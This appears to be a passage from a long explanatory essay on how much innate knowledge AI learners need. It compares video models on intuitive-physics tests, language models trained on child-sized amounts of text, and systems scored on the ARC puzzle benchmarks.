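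| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2, its successor | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos, Nvidia's video predictor | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that accepts video | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | Not reported | 96.4% |

The systems' scores are again the best of several runs. Bordes and colleagues think memory may be the main difficulty, since V-JEPA processes only a few seconds at a time. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the networks also did badly in scenes with a fixed camera.

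Neither more video nor a child's point of view made a visible difference to scores on IntPhys 2 in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025). V-JEPA scored 50% after training on 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three young children. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%, and a network trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%. However, the recordings cover only a small part of what the children saw and contain no information about how they moved or what they touched, which Su and colleagues suspect is important.

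### What happens when a ball goes out of sight

You can't tell from a total score whether a network predicts that a hidden object still exists. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested this more directly. They gave V-JEPA 2 a simulated video of a moving ball and hid the strip of the picture the ball was crossing. They then checked whether the predictor's output for that strip was closer to the representation of a scene with the ball or one without it.

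When the ball disappeared, the output of the version the researchers studied most closely was closer to the scene with the ball than to the scene without it in 92% of trials. About a quarter of a second later, this was true in none of them. The outputs of larger and smaller versions also stopped reflecting the ball within 0.3 seconds. When the researchers hid parts of the video in ways more like V-JEPA's training, one version's output reflected the ball for just over a second. If the ball had stopped moving before it disappeared, the output continued to reflect it in only 13% to 41% of trials, depending on the version.

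The encoder could represent the ball well when given the full picture, so the weakness was in the predictor. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the training method may encourage this weakness. V-JEPA's program usually hides the same part of the picture throughout a clip and leaves the surroundings visible, so the predictor can fill the gap from what is around it at that moment, without using earlier frames. Xie and Alanwar's experiments support this idea but don't isolate the cause.

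In simulation, the fault took little training to fix. After 3,000 more training steps on simulated balls in boxes, the share of trials in which the predictor's output included the ball when the box opened rose from 5% to 100%. The same training raised the network's score on IntPhys from 84% to 93%. Similar training without any boxes did the same for the score, but it did not teach the network to keep track of a hidden ball. A network can therefore score high on IntPhys without having learned object permanence.

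Xu and Cai measured V-JEPA's surprise only where and when something impossible happened, and compared it with the usual average over the whole picture. For a network trained on babies' head-camera videos, the two measures disagreed on 29% of pairs. Sometimes the network passed because of surprise in an irrelevant part of the scene, much as a baby might stare at the screen for reasons unrelated to the box.

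V-JEPA may contain more information about physics than its surprise reveals. Researchers can look for it by training a small extra network, called a probe, to classify events from V-JEPA's internal representations. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports about 58% on IntPhys 2 with a simple probe, and *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports roughly 55% to 68% across the video networks it covers. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) uses its own measure, on which V-JEPA 2 scores 41% with the simplest probe and 78% with one that can compare different moments in a video. However, a probe learns from labelled examples, so it may have learned some of the physics itself.

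### Whether objects must be built in

PLATO and V-JEPA were mostly evaluated on different tests, but Xu and Cai ran four V-JEPA networks on the videos that Piloto and colleagues had made for PLATO. On continuity, the network trained on three children's recordings scored about 80% by the usual measure, not far below PLATO's 89%. But its score dropped to 54% when Xu and Cai counted only surprise at the right place and time. On inertia, all four networks scored below 50%, compared with PLATO's 73%. PLATO had a large advantage because it had trained on videos from the same simulator and received perfect outlines of the objects.

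The evidence supports a limited version of Garrido and colleagues' claim. A network can learn to detect some impossible events in simple scenes without any built-in objects. The success of Xie and Alanwar's extra training also suggests that nothing about V-JEPA's general design prevents it from learning that hidden objects persist. No one has yet shown a network that acquires this expectation from ordinary video and applies it as reliably as people do. Until someone does, a builder who needs it has good reason to supply built-in objects, or at least training videos chosen to teach permanence, which is another way of putting human knowledge in.

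How much video a learner needs is hard to state as one number. PLATO's 28 hours and V-JEPA's 128 hours look small next to a baby's first 700, but PLATO was given outlines of the objects and V-JEPA was trained on its videos about 2,000 times over. On IntPhys 2, more than a million hours were not enough. The chick experiments suggest that a suitable learner could manage with far less, since some chicks developed object permanence in a few days without ever seeing one thing hide another.

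### What Dupoux, LeCun and Malik would still build in

LeCun told Marcus in 2017 that nothing on Marcus's list needed to be innate. His more recent position allows for a good deal of innate structure, though mostly of another kind. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that no animal starts with a randomly wired brain, and they describe an animal's initial state as "by no means a tabula rasa". Emmanuel Dupoux, a cognitive scientist, also co-authored the V-JEPA study and IntPhys 2.

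They complain that today's AI systems stop learning once companies release them, and that engineers make all the important decisions about training beforehand. They propose a machine with three parts. System A learns by observation, as V-JEPA does. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens. System M controls which of them learns, from what data, and when the machine explores, plans or rests. For example, if System A's predictions about a new toy keep failing, System M might have System B pick up the toy, and System M would then send the results to System A.

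Dupoux and colleagues would make System M fixed from the start. It could include simple detectors for things that deserve attention, as babies seem to have for faces and voices. Systems A and B would also begin with useful settings instead of random ones. An artificial form of evolution would find this starting design by running many simulated lives and keeping whatever made the machines learn well. People would write only the simulated environments and the measure of success, not a list of facts about objects such as McCarthy might have supplied.

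This proposal shifts the work of supplying built-in knowledge from programmers to computers. Each trial is a whole life, and Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of trials. If each life involved as much video as V-JEPA's training, a million lives would require 30 million years of video. They admit that the learners must first become far more efficient, and that fully autonomous learning of this breadth is "probably decades away". They argue for the design but have not built the system, so their paper does not show that it works.

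LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, which works on *world models*, networks that predict how their surroundings will change. Like V-JEPA, its work is based on the view that a machine should learn an abstract model of the world mainly from video and other sensory data. In LeCun's earlier plan for such a machine, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the machine would learn about objects, but its builders would permanently fix its "intrinsic cost". This is a measure of discomfort that the machine would try to keep low, much as hunger and pain guide an animal.

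## Language from a child's share of words

Word counts are a better way than hours of video to compare what a baby and a network learn from, because researchers can estimate how many words a child hears and train a network on the same number. The best-known modern argument for innate knowledge, made by the linguist Noam Chomsky, is also about language.

### The argument from scarce input

In the 1960s Chomsky argued that children hear too little to work out the grammar of their language without innate help. Linguists call this the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*. The usual example is how English speakers turn a statement into a question. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?", and a child might conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" to the front. The correct rule is to move the "is" that belongs to the main clause. Both rules give the same result for short sentences,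 but the first turns "The man who is tall is happy" into the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is happy?"

Children rarely hear sentences that show which rule is right. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that these make up less than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children, and they measured about 0.2% in their own collection. Parents don't explain the rule either, yet most children can form such questions by about age five. Chomsky concluded that children are born with language-specific biases that steer them away from the wrong rule.

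Since every learner needs a prior, the dispute is about whether children need one for grammar in particular. One obvious reply to Chomsky is that children hear many examples of even a rare kind of sentence. If a child hears 10 million words in five-word sentences, 0.1% of those sentences is 2,000 examples. The other obvious reply is that different kinds of sentences may provide indirect evidence. Someone who says "I saw the man who is tall" is using "the man who is tall" as a unit, which is evidence against a rule that ignores such units.

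Commercial language models form these questions easily, but they have had far more evidence than any child. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while current models train on trillions. A pattern too rare for a child to notice could turn up many millions of times in that much text. To test Chomsky's argument, researchers need networks trained on no more words than a child hears.

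### BabyLM's word limits

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a contest to train the best language model on a child-sized amount of text. Its main track allows 100 million words, the upper estimate of how many a 13-year-old has encountered. A smaller track allows 10 million, near the low end of estimates for a five-year-old. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) kept both limits for this year's contest and added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

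Entrants can choose their own text or use the organisers' collection. In the 100-million-word version, about 29 million words come from conversations between children and adults, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from an encyclopedia in simple English. Most of the rest is adult conversation.

At first the contest limited only the size of the collection, so a model could read the same text hundreds of times. In 2024 the organisers noticed that models with more passes did better. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a new limit that counts repeats. A model may read a billion words in the main track and 100 million in the smaller one, which allows ten passes through a full-sized collection. This is still more repetition than a child gets, since no child hears a whole childhood's conversation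 ten times. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) adds that researchers still don't agree on what a realistic collection would contain, and that words from a television may not help a child as much as words from a parent who is pointing at something.

To test grammar, the organisers use pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect:

- The boy said the girl likes herself.
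- The boy said the girl likes himself.

The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence (here the first) a higher probability than the other. Guessing would score 50%. The test suits small models because they don't have to understand a question or write an answer.

Models trained on a child's share of words score high on the BabyLM Challenge's tests. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first contest's winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words on those tests. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, scored about 86% on BLiMP, the contest's main set of sentence pairs, after training on 100 million words, and about 81% after 10 million (Charpentier and Samuel, *GPT or BERT: Why Not Both?*, 2024). People agree with BLiMP's answers about 89% of the time. In 2025 GPT-BERT was one of the baselines, and no entry in the 100-million-word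 track beat them.

None of these winners relied on hand-written grammar rules. The 2023 winner changed the network's layout so that each layer learned how much to use from every earlier layer. GPT-BERT learns from the same sentence both by predicting the next word, like an ordinary language model, and by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, like the older BERT models. Winners in 2025 included a *diffusion* model, which learns to restore damaged text, and a *mixture of experts*, which uses only some parts of the network for each word.

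The most popular idea in 2025 was to imitate childhood by training on easy text before hard text, but Charpentier and colleagues found that changes to the network or its training task worked better. This result favours improving a general learner over copying human development. However, Mueller and colleagues found in 2024 that scores rose with the amount of computing used in training, so some of the early progress came from training longer on the same words.

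### The sentences Chomsky had in mind

A high average on BLiMP could hide failures on the few rules that matter most to Chomsky's argument, so Yang and colleagues built a test from four of them. The first is the rule for questions. The second concerns *islands*, parts of a sentence that a question word can't refer into. English allows "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" but not "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" The third is *binding*, the rule about "herself" and "himself" in the pair above. The fourth limits when "want to" can shrink to "wanna". English allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?"

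They trained networks of the same design as GPT-2, an early language model, on collections of 10 to 100 million words. From one version of each smaller collection, they removed every sentence that directly demonstrated one of the rules. For comparison, they also built a much simpler program that predicts each word from counts of short word sequences. The table gives the share of pairs each got right, along with results from older experiments on children:

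| Rule | Network, 10 million words, no direct examples | Network, 100 million words | Sequence counts, 100 million words | GPT-2, far more text | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68% | 82% | 64% | 95% | 78–93% at ages 4 to 5 |
| Questions | 56% | 52% | 58% | 79% | 80% at about 5 |
| Binding | 53% | 73% | 43% | 78% | 89% at about 6 |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 92% | 74% | 44% | No percentage given |

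The children had to speak or act out sentences with toys, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the networks'.

The results for islands and binding are the best evidence against Chomsky. The networks did much better than the sequence counts, so they had learned more than which words tend to appear together. Direct examples made no consistent difference, which suggests that other sentences carry useful evidence. The "wanna" result is less impressive, since the sequence counts did nearly as well at 10 million words. GPT-2 probably did badly on "wanna" because it learned from written text, where the word is rare.

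The networks barely did better than chance on questions, the original example, and training on ten times as many words did not help. Yang and colleagues correctly count 56% as above chance, but a child who scored 56% would not have learned the rule. GPT-5.4, a recent commercial model, scored over 90% on every type of pair, so flawed pairs do not explain the low scores. Yang and colleagues also mention a stricter test in which models trained on up to 100 million words failed to learn two of the island rules.

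The training text may also have inflated the networks' results, because about 22 million words of the largest collection are children's stories written by a language model trained on vast amounts of text.

Yang and colleagues then tried three ways of building a helpful bias into networks trained on 10 million words. They trained one network on strings of nested brackets before it saw any English, to prepare it for phrases inside phrases. They guided a second with diagrams of how the words in each sentence depend on one another. They restricted a third mainly to recent words at first, then gradually relaxed the limit to imitate a child's growing memory. The sentence diagrams and the memory limit improved scores on broad tests of grammar. On the four rules, each method helped in some cases but not others, and none consistently closed the gap with children. Children may have a better prior for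 these rules, but nobody has yet specified it and shown that it works.

### A camera on one child's head

BabyLM's models learn words without encountering the things they describe. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on both words and images. The data came from Sam, an Australian boy who sometimes wore a head camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months. MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI how kids learn language* (2024) puts the recordings at 61 hours, about 1% of the time he was awake. They yielded 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances.

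The network converts each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training moves the two lists closer together if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and farther apart if they didn't. The pairing is unreliable, because adults often talk about things the child isn't looking at. In one frame, Sam is looking at a toy for sorting shapes while a parent says "You like the string." But over many examples, "ball" occurs with balls more often than with anything else.

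The network picked the frame from Sam's life that matched a word, out of four options, about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored about 67%. In PsyPost's *AI autonomously learns language through the experience of a single child in groundbreaking study* (2024), Vong concludes that general learning from associations is enough to explain how children start learning words.

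That claim is reasonable for the names of familiar objects, which made up nearly all of the test. But the network received written transcripts, so it never had to find the words in a stream of sound. It also learned from still frames, which help little with a word like "give".

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, have turned this kind of learning into a public challenge, with tests of language, vision and the link between them. They trained models on several kinds of data, from closely matched pictures and captions to recordings from head cameras worn by babies and adults. They report that models that do well with tidy web data fail on head-camera data, where words and sights match only loosely. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, in *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, reports that the children's recordings total around 1,000 hours. If so, the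 challenge offers about 16 times as much video as Vong and colleagues had, and the problem is still unsolved.

### Eight children, eight networks

A project at Princeton recorded a much larger share of children's lives than Sam's 1%. Its researchers put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day over roughly the first 1,000 days of a child's life. In *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), they trained separate networks for eight of the children, each using only the speech recorded around that child, in the order it occurred.

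Each network starts from random weights and learns in two overlapping stages. One part sorts every 20 milliseconds of sound into one of 512 categories it creates. Another part learns to predict which category comes next. The researchers count a word as learned when this second part can reliably predict its sounds. At the end of each simulated day, the network also goes over speech from that day and earlier ones, drawing more often on recent days. Raviv and colleagues compare this to the replay of memories during sleep.

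The network for a girl the researchers call Coral had learned 38 of the 39 English speech sounds by about 15 months. At 12 months, Coral understood 97 of the 649 words on a standard checklist, according to her parents, and her network had learned 91. On average, the eight children's networks reached each stage of vocabulary growth within 22 days of the children themselves.

This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers adjusted three settings for each child using that child's vocabulary record. They matched one setting, which controls when the network starts learning sequences in earnest, to the age at which the child knew half of the words. This built a good deal of the timing of the child's learning into the network. The network also learned something different from what Coral did. Her parents reported words she understood, while the network only predicted sounds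 and had no way to connect "ball" with a ball.

The speech was also easier than what the children heard. Raviv and colleagues transcribed the recordings and had a computer read the transcripts aloud in eight clear voices, which removed the background noise and most of the natural variation.

Even with this help, the networks needed a great deal of input. Coral heard about 10 million words a year, roughly the top of the usual range for young children. With 30% of her daily speech, still within that range, the network learned only 80 of the 649 words by 24 months, and with 10% it learned none. It also needed 25 to 30 passes over each day's speech, since one to five were too few. That makes at least 250 million words of practice a year. The study is good evidence that a network can discover speech sounds and word forms without built-in knowledge of English, but it doesn't show that a network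 can do so as efficiently as a child.

### Practising on invented languages

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to make a neural network learn from fewer examples by giving it the prior of a Bayesian learner, meaning the probability that learner assigns to each possible grammar before it sees any sentences. A Bayesian learner revises these probabilities as sentences come in, and it can learn from very few examples if its prior is good. But the calculations become impractical for anything as large as English. A neural network can handle English but usually needs far more examples.

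They began with a Bayesian model that defines simple artificial languages by combining basic operations, such as repeating a symbol or putting one sequence inside another. The fewer operations a language needs, the more probable it is. One such language contains "ab", "aabb", "aaabbb" and so on, always with as many b's as a's. The network then practised on languages drawn at random from this model:

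1. The program draws a language and generates some strings from it.
2. It makes a copy of the network and trains the copy on some of the strings.
3. It tests the copy on other strings from the same language.
4. It changes the *original* network's weights so that a copy would do better on such a test, then draws another language.

In simplified form, with w for the original weights, the two updates are

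copy = w − a × (slope of the error on the training strings)

new w = w − b × (slope of the copy's error on the test strings)

where a and b set the size of each step. The "slope" says how the error changes as each weight changes. After 25,000 languages, the original network knows no particular language, but its weights are a good place from which to learn a new one that is probable under the Bayesian model.

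Given between ten and a few thousand strings from 56 test languages, the network learned about as well as a Bayesian learner. McCoy and Griffiths then trained it on English text. It predicted ordinary text only slightly better than a network that started from random weights. The benefit was clearer for recursion, where one phrase contains another of the same kind, and for priming, the tendency to expect a sentence structure that has just occurred. These gains are modest, but they came without restricting what the network could later learn.

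*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that McCoy and Griffiths's method doesn't transfer a prior at all. A Bayesian learner's prior influences the result throughout learning, whereas the method only sets the network's starting weights, which further training can change. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had, it began to memorise the training strings and got worse at predicting new ones.

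They also found the original measure of success too generous, because it counted only the 25 most common strings in each language. After training on 1,000 strings from the "aabb" language, none with more than 16 a's, the network got a perfect score on that measure, but it could not predict where a string should end once there were more than 38 a's. The Bayesian learner had found the actual rule, which works for any number of a's.

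Well and colleagues are right that the network didn't learn to count as a Bayesian learner does. But after training on only ten strings, the longest with four a's, it could correctly end strings containing as many as 51 a's. Starting weights that make this possible are a prior in the broad sense, though a weaker one than McCoy and Griffiths claimed, and its influence fades with training.

### Languages that no child could learn

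Chomsky has another objection to using language models as evidence about children. In a 2023 essay in the New York Times, he and two co-authors argued that these models can learn languages that humans can't as easily as languages that humans can. If so, a model's success with English would be weak evidence of how people learn it, because the model would have learned almost any language.

*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Julie Kallini and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim by training GPT-2 from scratch on altered versions of English. Some had shuffled words, some had partly reversed sentences, and others put a marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural exactly four words after the verb. No known human language has a rule that depends on counting words this way. GPT-2 learned English more easily than the altered languages, including those with the counting rule, so it does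 have some bias toward languages like ours.

It is less clear that people have the same preference. Randomly shuffled text is harder for any learner to predict. The linguist Tim Hunter also objected to the main comparison, in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-Based Ones* (2024). In the control language the marker came right next to the verb, so GPT-2 may have found a nearby marker easier than a distant one. A test for a human-like preference would need a control language whose marker is also some distance from the verb, but in a position that depends on the structure of the sentence.

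Studies with more languages have found a weaker effect. Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 12 languages in *Anything Goes?* (2025). The model usually learned a real language more easily than altered versions of it, but it learned some impossible languages more easily than some real ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), by Imry Ziv and colleagues, used a wider range of alterations and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the real and impossible versions equally easily.

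These results matter more to a linguist than to someone building a general intelligence, because being able to learn languages people can't wouldn't make a machine worse. But a learner that can consider more possible languages usually needs more examples to find the right one, which may partly explain why networks need more words than children do.

### Grammar arrives before knowledge

A general learner trained on about as many words as a child hears picks up much of English grammar. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) found that models from the 2024 BabyLM contest could even distinguish some sentence patterns that look identical. Such learners weaken Chomsky's argument, although the rule for forming questions is still a good example in its favor.

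The same models learn very little about the world. GPT-BERT scored about 58% on a test of basic knowledge about objects, people and places, where guessing would score 50%. Training on images as well as text has not solved this problem so far, as no entry in BabyLM's text-and-image track beat the organisers' baselines in 2024 or 2025. Children also seem to learn words faster as they learn more of them, and Turing hoped for the same effect in his child machine. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports no such acceleration in language models.

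Small models also can't pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, an ability that makes large models useful. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models this way but had to give up the idea. They cite earlier research in which the mechanism for this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or pieces of words. A five-year-old, who has heard perhaps 50 million words at most, can learn the rules of a new game from a short explanation.

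## ARC: one test for systems with different starting points

Five-year-olds can pick up a new task from very little, which small language models can't do. In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, defined intelligence around that ability and published a set of puzzles, ARC, to measure it. The puzzles require no language and, in principle, no knowledge beyond what a small child has. Researchers have since tested hand-written programs, tiny networks and the largest commercial models on them, so the scores allow a rare comparison between very different base systems.

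### Why skill alone shows little

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a builder can give a system skill at any one task by supplying either knowledge or practice. If a programmer writes a chatbot's answer to every question, the intelligence is the programmer's. A program could instead learn from practice by storing every situation it meets with a good response, then handling each new situation by copying the response to the most similar old one. With unlimited practice it could play any video game well, but nothing it had stored would help with a different game. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its opening to the public, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

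Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its priors and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. For systems that reach the same level of skill, his formula comes down to an average over tasks of

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

A task's difficulty is high when the simplest solution to the practice examples fails in the test. Priors and experience count only if they contain information relevant to the task. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 0.6, and two systems both start with priors worth 0.2. One masters the task with experience worth 0.2 and scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5. The other needs experience worth 0.6 and scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75, so it is half as intelligent on this task.

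Nobody can measure a real system's priors this precisely, so Chollet recommended comparing only systems whose priors are similar. People can't set aside the knowledge they were born with, so a fair test for people and machines has to assume that knowledge and nothing else. To list that knowledge, he used a four-part version of core knowledge that covers objects, agents, number and geometry. A machine that starts with less than this can still take the test, at a disadvantage, but one that starts with more shouldn't.

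He also wrote that general AI systems should "hard-code as fundamental priors" these same principles. That doesn't follow from the argument about fair tests. By his own formula, a machine that reached the same skill from the same experience with *fewer* priors would be more intelligent. His better argument is that innate assumptions make human learning so efficient. That is a reason for a machine to have core knowledge, but it doesn't require programmers to write it in.

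### One puzzle, solved in words

Chollet called his puzzles the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, and the original set of 1,000 is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from about three pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The solver must then draw the "after" for a new "before" and get every square right. A typical grid has 9 rows and 10 columns, and with ten colours there are 10^90 ways to fill it in, so a random guess has almost no chance of being right.

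In one puzzle, each "before" contains a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart, and in each "after" the red shape is touching the blue one. Suppose that in the test grid the red shape fills rows 2 and 3, and the blue shape begins directly below it in row 9. A solver could reason as follows:

1. Neighbouring squares of the same colour belong together, so the grid contains two objects. (Objects are cohesive.)
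2. The red shape in each "after" is the one from the "before" in a new place, while the blue one has stayed put. (Objects persist.)
3. The red shape has moved in a straight line towards the blue one. (Basic geometry, perhaps helped by the idea that the red shape has a goal.)
4. It stopped when the two touched, without overlapping. (Objects are solid and affect each other by contact.)
5. Five empty rows separate the shapes in the test grid, so the red shape moves down five rows, to rows 7 and 8.

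These are much the same expectations that psychologists look for in babies. Without them, "move everything red down five rows" describes this answer as well as "move the red shape until it touches the blue one", but the first rule fails when the blue shape is on the left.

### Programs made from hand-written operations

Chollet sketched a solver that followed his own advice. Programmers would write a language of small operations that expressed core knowledge, such as finding the objects in a grid or moving an object until it touches another. The solver would combine these operations into programs, keep the programs that turned every "before" into its "after", and run the most promising on the test grid. He thought writing this language was critical to progress towards general AI.

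The first big contest, in 2020, was a fair trial of the idea. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that 913 teams entered. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, and entrants mostly copied this approach for the next three years. The weakness of this approach is that the number of programs to search multiplies with every extra step.

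In 2025 the foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles often combine several rules. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, the designers also removed every test puzzle that an entry in the 2020 contest had solved. That made the new set especially hard for programs of this kind.

AlexNot, a recent symbolic program with no neural network, has done better on ARC than one might expect. Case and Danger describe it in their self-published 2026 paper, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot looks for the program that gives the shortest description of a puzzle's examples. An evolutionary search varies the candidates, and hand-written detectors for core-knowledge patterns suggest what to try. It solved 16 of ARC-AGI-2's 120 public test puzzles (13.33%), at $0.000035 per puzzle. Anyone can study the public puzzles while writing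 detectors, so the score may overstate the program's ability. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

### Small networks that start from random weights

At the other extreme are networks trained only on puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two that won prizes. One of them, the Tiny Recursive Model, has 7 million weights, far fewer than a typical language model. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers, and revises them up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

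CompressARC has only 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains only on that puzzle's grids, for about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. It is trained to reproduce the known grids from as short a description as possible. Describing the grids by their rule takes less information than storing every square, so the shortest description tends to produce the right missing grid too. CompressARC scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1's test puzzles and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

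This is about as little experience as a learner could have, but the base system starts with some built-in knowledge. The network's layout makes it treat rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, which covers part of the geometry on Chollet's list. CompressARC matched the 2020 winner's 20% on ARC-AGI-1 without a library of operations, though on a different set of test puzzles.

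### Language models trained on more puzzles

NVARC, an entry from Nvidia, won the 2025 contest. The team started with a language model of 4 billion weights, generated many artificial puzzles, and trained the model on them. The team also used *test-time training*, in which the model keeps learning during the test. Typically, the program rotates or recolours the grids in a new puzzle's examples to make extra ones, then adjusts the weights to predict each "after" grid before it attempts the real question.

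NVARC solved 24.03% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles at about $0.20 per puzzle. Its cost had to be low because the contest limited each entry to $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. NVARC got some of its prior knowledge from human text and some from puzzles its builders had generated for that purpose. Chollet had hoped to prevent builders from generating such puzzles by using ones that were hard to mass-produce.

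### How general models overtook the rest

For five years, scores on ARC-AGI-1 hardly improved, even though language models grew 50,000-fold, according to ARC Prize. Scores rose in late 2024 with models that work through a problem at length before answering. General models still did very poorly on ARC-AGI-2 at first, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a best score of 3.0% in May 2025. By July 2026, the best verified score was 92.5%.

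The table gives scores for each kind of entrant. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some hidden, so small differences mean little. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Entrant | Starting point | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner, 2020 | Hand-written operations | About 20% | – | – |
| AlexNot, 2026 | Hand-written core knowledge | – | 13.33% | $0.000035 a puzzle |
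| CompressARC, 2025 | Random weights, one puzzle at a time | 20% | 4% | 20 minutes a puzzle on one graphics card |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | Random weights, puzzles only | 45% | 8% | – |
| NVARC, 2025 | Language model plus artificial puzzles | – | 24.03% | $0.20 a puzzle |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | General model | – | 31% | $0.81 a puzzle |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | General model | 97.5% | 90.4% | – |

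The figures for Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Most people would probably score below 90%. At least two people solved each test puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, but the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that on some puzzles only two to five of nine testers found the intended answer. Those puzzles may be hard or may have more than one reasonable answer.

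Some of the gains came from software that people wrote around the models. Chollet and colleagues verified one such program, from the company Poetiq, which had Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers. The score rose from 31% to 54%, while the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle.

### Games without instructions

Chollet admitted in 2019 that a better test would let the solver ask questions and try things out. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The designers allowed only core knowledge, so the games contain no words, numbers, arrows or pictures of real things such as keys.

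The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a typical person among those who completed the level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

To score a level, the test divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the model needs, then squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and gets stuck on the fourth scores 6/15, or 40%. Because of the squaring, blind trial and error scores close to zero, and a model can score very low even if it slowly completes many levels.

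When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best general model scored 0.50%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and then Opus 5 reached 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for preserving its reasoning between moves.

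Such a large gap makes it important to know which kinds of help are fair. OpenAI had already complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in reply, ruled out software that is made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use.

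An earlier experiment explains why he draws the line there. Researchers wrote software to help Claude Opus 4.6 with a few of the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the software raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. The researchers had supplied strategies for particular games, which is much narrower knowledge than the expectation that objects persist.

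With OpenAI's system, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games, and it admits that this was wrong. People are still much cheaper. Astra's run on the standard set-up cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 a game plus $5 for each one they completed.

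### What the models had practised before the test

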